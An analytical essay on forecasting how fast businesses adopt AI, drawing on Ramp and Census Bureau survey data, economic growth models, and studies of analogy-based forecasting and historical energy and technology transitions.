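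Growth was uneven in between. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth in November 2025, with the share at 45 per cent. A forecaster who fitted a curve that month and made the error Van den Bulte and Lilien describe might have concluded that the ceiling was close to 45 per cent. By the following March the share had passed 50 per cent. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) again found growth slowing in August, but growth picked up slightly in the next two months. Forecasters can also set the ceiling too high. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", which Ramp's own index doesn't support.

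The industry figures are a better reason to doubt 80 per cent. In September 2026, 79.9 per cent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, paid for AI, almost unchanged from August. The share was 43.2 per cent in construction and 33.0 per cent in hotels and restaurants. For the share across all businesses to reach 80 per cent, paying for AI would have to be as common overall as it is in the information sector now.

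### The same projection against the Census Bureau's survey

Epoch AI's projection was about American businesses, but Ramp's index covers only its own customers, a self-selected group that Ramp (2025) concedes may be more likely to adopt AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) misses this distinction and takes the index to show that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI.

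The Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. For March 2026, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts AI use at 50.4 per cent among Ramp's customers and 18.9 per cent in the Census survey. Ramp thinks surveys miss use because the questions are unclear. Its own data miss free tools and employees' personal accounts, so the true share among its customers is, if anything, higher.

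Changes in wording make the government series hard to extend. According to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, and has since asked about AI used in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share saying yes rose from about 12 per cent in September 2025 to about 30 per cent in February 2026. Fitting a curve across that break would treat the effect of the new wording as rapid growth in AI use.

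In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share of businesses saying yes was 24.6 per cent just before the change, and 24.2 and then 25.0 per cent after it. More businesses now answer that they don't know, 13.9 per cent according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has shown that the new name is the reason.

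The government's readings from November 2025 to early October 2026 all use the same wording, and rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent. If every business eventually adopts AI, that rise implies a takeover time of just under nine years. Ramp's figures show a much higher share of businesses using AI, but their rise over almost the same period implies a similar takeover time of just over nine years. The share would reach 80 per cent in autumn 2031 on the government's figures and around the start of 2029 on Ramp's. Both dates assume that every business will eventually adopt AI, which a single year of data can't confirm.

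A third measure falls between them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

Over short periods, asking businesses about their plans has predicted AI adoption well without any curve. About 9 per cent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 per cent of businesses surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI six months later. Actual use six months on ranged from 20.6 to 25.0 per cent, and by the end it was slightly higher than planned. Plans like these don't cover 2028, though.

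We could infer little about working hours from even an accurate forecast of 80 per cent adoption. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it pays anything for AI in a month, and the median paying firm spent $15.70 per employee in September. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data.

### Delay inside models of AI and growth

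Some researchers model the whole economy instead of fitting a curve, and their models need some assumption about the lag. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power and research, computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and automating tasks raises output, which pays for more investment.

The delays in GATE come mostly from building computing power and other capital. The cost of adding computing power rises faster than the amount added, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand quickly, so the model spreads investment over years. Other capital has adjustment costs too. GATE also separates the range of tasks AI can do from the number of AI workers that the available chips can run, so a task can be automatable well before AI does much of it. Users can change the size of the frictions and rerun the model.

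These frictions are more like Patel's shortage of chips than the slow reorganisation of factories that David describes. GATE assumes a single planner who invests to maximise consumption over time and doesn't need a decade to discover how to rearrange the machines. A forecaster who thinks that reorganising firms is the main obstacle should therefore treat GATE's dates as too early. Raising the cost of chips in the model would be a poor way to represent the missing delay.

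Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published while he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, handles the lag mainly through a definition. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. A task counts once using AI for it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and workflow changes, so longer delays fall outside the definition.

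If every task takes another ten years to spread through the economy, both ends of Davidson's interval move ten years later, and it still lasts three years. But suppose the early systems take ten years to spread and the final ones, which can help with their own deployment, take two. The final systems would then be in use five years after the interval starts, before the early ones had finished spreading. Slow adoption of today's tools would then not show how fast later ones will spread.

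A lag in adoption can also delay the capability itself, if money from deployed AI pays for the next round of research. In an invented example, a capability requires a million times more computing input than exists today, and input grows tenfold every two years. Once AI that needs a hundred times today's input is in wide use, its revenue speeds that growth to tenfold a year. With no lag, the capability and its economic effects both arrive after 8 years. If every system takes three years to spread, the extra revenue starts three years later, the capability arrives after 9.5 years, and its economic effects come after 12.5, which is 4.5 years later than with no lag.

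The delay to the capability would be much smaller if AI companies' use of their own models drives most of the progress, as Alexander and his colleagues expect.

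## How well analogies predict adoption, and how to choose them

Nearly all of these forecasts base their delay on earlier technologies. Researchers have tested this method on narrower problems than the spread of AI. In some tests, experts use past cases to predict the outcome of a dispute or project. In others, a model uses the sales of old products to predict the sales of new ones.

### Experts and their similar cases

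*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a formal version of what Kahneman did when he asked Seymour Fox about other textbook teams. The researchers sent experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Some experts picked the most likely outcome from a short list. Others wrote down similar cases, rated how similar each was from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one on the list. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's top-rated case as that expert's forecast.

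Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 per cent of the time, barely better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. The forecasts based on similar cases were right 46 per cent of the time.

The draft paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) breaks the results down by how many similar cases the expert could think of. Accuracy was 38 per cent with one case and 56 per cent with two or more. This doesn't show that averaging helps, because each forecast came from a single case either way. Experts with several cases in mind may have found a closer match, or may just have known more. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 cases, in four different ways, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 per cent. Using the case the expert judged closest therefore seemed to work better than pooling, but the gap is only about six points across eight conflicts.

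The draft also gives a reason to be wary of naming a precedent and then adjusting the date by feel. In 22 instances, experts made a prediction that contradicted the similar cases they had named. They were right 25 per cent of the time, and would have been right 45 per cent of the time if they had followed the cases.

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and fewer people answered the longer questionnaire, so those who did may have been more diligent. Later tests also found a benefit, but its size varied. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, found an average improvement of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgment. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, cite a review in which errors fell by 40 per cent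 on average over ten comparisons. In their own test, 55 "semi-experts" forecast the results of a disguised European space mission. Using similar cases improved the forecasts, especially when people pooled the cases in groups, whereas Green and Armstrong had found no gain from collaboration.

All these studies compare analogies with unaided judgment, which is an easy standard to beat, and few of them test estimates of how long something will take. One exception is an older experiment that Green and Armstrong describe, in which 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first thought about similar tasks were twice as likely to finish by the time they had estimated.

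### Forecasting new electronics from old

Companies often have to forecast a product's sales before anyone has bought it. When managers were forecasting subscriptions to satellite television in the 1990s, they considered whether it would spread like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and chose cable. That forecast did well, but the researchers had only five observations to check it against.

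Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran a larger test in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. They fitted the Bass model to the sales of each of 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, such as the video recorder and the fax machine, then used the resulting coefficients to forecast sales of 21 later products, including the DVD player, the digital camera and the smartphone. To find the closest precedent, they compared products on 13 features, such as portability, usefulness to a small business, and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy the product.

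The table gives the average error, which is the typical miss in a year's sales as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best single precedent, picked in hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 precedents | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar precedents | 53.4% |
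| The most similar precedent | 64.9% |
| One precedent picked at random | 69.3% |

The most similar precedent did not predict adoption significantly better than a random one. Averaging several precedents helped, but most of the gain came from the first five or six. Similarity may matter once a forecaster uses several cases. Excluding the personal video recorder, whose errors were very large, the five most similar precedents had an error of 46.8 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for all 23. Goodwin and colleagues advise caution about that difference.

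Results for individual technologies vary widely around the averages. Using the three most similar precedents instead of only the most similar one cut the error from 67 to 29 per cent for the smartphone but raised it from 164 to 269 per cent for the personal video recorder.

These results also make forecasting look more accurate than it would be in practice. Goodwin and colleagues took each product's eventual market size from its later sales, which a real forecaster would not know. They excluded precedents with fewer than five years of sales, which they acknowledge favours products that survived. Even with these advantages, forecasts based on similar products were off by about half.

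One reason is that the newer products spread faster than the older ones. The regression method, which predicted each product's coefficients from its features, underestimated the imitation coefficient by 0.26 on average. For example, if the true coefficient is 0.66 and the forecaster uses 0.40, the logistic approximation gives a takeover time of 11 years instead of under 7.

Choosing precedents from the same industry doesn't solve the problem either. Goodwin and colleagues examined 54 products in five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference in the coefficients between groups. Forecasters therefore learn little about how fast AI will be adopted by classifying it as software.

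The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why the case rated most similar did best in Green and Armstrong's test while the most similar case did badly in Goodwin's. An expert who has lived through a takeover can judge which features matter in the next one, but the sales test weighted its 13 features equally, relevant or not. Predicting a strike or a settlement also takes less precision than predicting sales for each year. Forecasting AI timelines is more like forecasting sales, so averaging across analogies is safer.

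### Fast and slow energy transitions

Energy researchers have had almost the same argument as AI forecasters. One side, led by the geographer Vaclav Smil, holds that a country or the world takes decades to move from one energy source to another. Sovacool's *How long will it take?* contrasts that mainstream view with more recent evidence. His *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016) lists ten fast cases, in nearly all of which a technology went from 1 to 25 per cent of its market in 1 to 16 years. Gas stoves in Indonesia took 3 years, nuclear electricity in France took 11 and air conditioning in the United States took 16.

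Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool's fast transitions and the slow ones were measured differently. Historians of slow transitions usually count the years to 50 per cent of the market, while Sovacool stopped at 25 per cent, which makes his transitions look shorter. Grubler and colleagues doubled his figures to compensate and dropped Kuwait's move to oil and Brazil's flex-fuel cars as not comparable. The resulting takeover times were 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for the slow transitions in western Europe.

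Doubling the figures is too much. On the logistic curve that Grubler and colleagues use, going from 1 to 25 per cent takes about four fifths of the takeover time, so the figures need to rise by only a quarter, to roughly 4 to 20 years. That leaves a wider gap between the two groups than the reply suggests.

Their objection to the Brazilian case is stronger. In Brazil, cars that can run on either petrol or ethanol made up 90 per cent of new sales by 2009, but only 40 per cent of registered cars in 2010. The mix of cars on the road changes much more slowly than the mix of new sales because it includes cars sold in earlier years. American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to all new cars within a year, but it took ten years for 80 per cent of the fleet to have them. Measuring AI adoption by its share of new software projects would similarly give an earlier date than measuring its share of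 all software in use.

The cases also start at different stages. Technologies go through a slow period of experimentation before they take off. In a sample of 16 energy technologies that Grubler and colleagues cite, it took an average of 22 years to go from first sales to 2.5 per cent of potential users. Sovacool's fast cases begin after that period, often in countries that adopted a product already perfected elsewhere.

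Sovacool makes a similar point about his own cases. Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars took one year from the start of the national programme, but more than eighty from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. Oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market, but nearly all of that growth came between 1900 and 1925.

After these corrections, the remaining differences in adoption speed depend mostly on what was changing. Grubler and colleagues show this with transport, which changed at similar speeds in the United States and the Soviet Union despite their opposite economic systems.

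| What changed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Steam locomotives gave way to newer ones on the same tracks | 12 years | 13 years |
| Railways improved their existing tracks | 26 years | 27 years |
| The railway network grew | 54 years | 37 and 44 years, in two waves |
| All transport networks grew | 80 years | 80 years |

A new device that fits into an existing system can spread in about a decade, while a new system takes several. Sovacool thinks that governments and engineers who have studied past transitions may manage the next one faster. Grubler and colleagues accept that some cities, sectors or technologies can change quickly, but they expect a worldwide change to take many decades. Measuring transitions the same way would not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on whether the next transition is a new device or a new system. The same question applies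 to AI, since a chatbot resembles the new locomotive and an economy reorganised around AI workers resembles the network.

### Choosing precedents by their features

Cameron Roberts and Gregory Nemet have proposed a way to choose historical analogues systematically rather than using whichever one comes to mind. The researcher defines the present problem, lists the features a useful precedent must share with it, and screens a wide pool of cases against that list before studying a few in depth. The method still requires judgment, but critics can dispute a particular feature or score instead of offering a rival anecdote.

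The screening needs a large pool of technologies. Nemet and others have built one, HATCH (Historical Adoption of Technology), which records how technologies spread in fields such as energy, farming, transport and household goods. It still favours technologies that spread far enough for someone to keep statistics on them.

Past studies suggest that unit size is one feature to compare when choosing an analogy. In 2020, Charlie Wilson and colleagues found that small, modular energy technologies, such as solar panels, tend to spread faster than large, lumpy ones, such as nuclear plants. Buyers risk less on each unit, and makers learn from producing many. AI is small and modular for its users, who can buy one month of access, but the data centres and chip factories behind it are large, lumpy investments. On this evidence, AI use should spread quickly until computing capacity runs short.

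Grubler and colleagues also describe two classic studies of how industrial innovations spread, one covering 12 innovations and the other 22. Takeover times ranged from 2 years, for the tin can in American brewing, to 52 years, for a humidity instrument in British weaving. The size of the investment, its expected profitability and the industry explained most of the differences. In one study, an innovation that cost twice as much had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

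The next table applies the idea to AI by scoring five common precedents and three AI products on five features, with 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high. The scores are rough judgments, and many could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Technology | Purchase cost | New infrastructure | Reorganising work | Regulation | Improvement while spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
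| PC | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Internet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Smartphone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cloud software, which firms rent online | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI coding agent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AI system that decides on medical treatment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the differences between two rows gives a crude distance, where 0 means identical scores.

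| Precedent | Chatbot | Coding agent | Medical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| PC | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Internet | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Smartphone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cloud software | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The chatbot is most like the smartphone and cloud software, and least like the electric factory. The coding agent matches the PC, because a firm that hands it whole tasks has to change how programmers divide, test and review their work. If that change were only moderate, the internet would be just as close a match.

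The medical system is very different from all five precedents, none of which faced heavy regulation. Someone forecasting AI in hospitals should look for others, such as new drugs, medical scanners or earlier diagnostic software. The right reference class also depends on how people use the model. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion counts as a chatbot user, even if the same model could run the medical system.

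The scores leave out how much the adopter gains, although profitability was one of the strongest factors in the two industrial studies. This omission may matter a lot for coding agents. The match with the PC suggests a slow reorganisation of offices, but OpenAI's researchers, who stand to gain more than most firms, have taken up coding agents very fast. The last column does not help to choose among the five precedents, because all five improved a lot as they spread.

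### A procedure for forecasters

The tests and disputes above support the following steps. The examples concern coding agents.

1. Name the milestone, including the unit and the place. "Half of American programmers hand a whole task to an agent every week" is a milestone that a survey could check, and "coding agents go mainstream" is not.
2. Match the start dates. If the clock for agents starts when anyone could buy one, the clock for the PC should start when shops sold it.
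3. Include failures. Software firms in the 1980s sold tools that were supposed to automate much of programming, and many buyers gave up on them.
4. Use several classes. Goodwin and colleagues' results suggest five or six precedents, chosen for stated features, instead of the single best match.
5. Report the spread. Give the earliest and latest dates that the precedents imply, as well as the middle one.
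6. Test the method on past technologies, using only what a forecaster could have known at the time.

Forecasters most often skip the last step, testing the method on past technologies, though even a rough test is revealing. From the takeover times worked out earlier for factory motors, household electricity, radio, television, the telephone, the PC and the tablet, we can forecast three, using for each only the technologies that had largely finished spreading when it went on sale.

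| Technology | Precedents available | Their average | Their range | Actual takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, 1945 | 3 | 26 years | 16 to 32 years | 12 years |
| PC, 1981 | 5 | 28 years | 12 to 48 years | 32 years |
| Tablet, 2010 | 6 | 28 years | 12 to 48 years | about 5 years |

The average of the precedents was close for the PC but too slow by a factor of more than two for television and more than five for the tablet. Only the PC fell inside the range of its precedents, so a forecaster who reported the full range would still have been wrong about television and the tablet, which were both adopted faster than any of their precedents.

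Giving more weight to recent cases, as Goodwin and colleagues suggest, doesn't reliably fix this. In 1981 the two newest precedents were radio and television, whose takeover times averaged 14 years, less than half the PC's. Three cases, all successes, are too few to show how much wider the range should be, but they give some reason to extend the range for AI at both ends, and further at the fast end.
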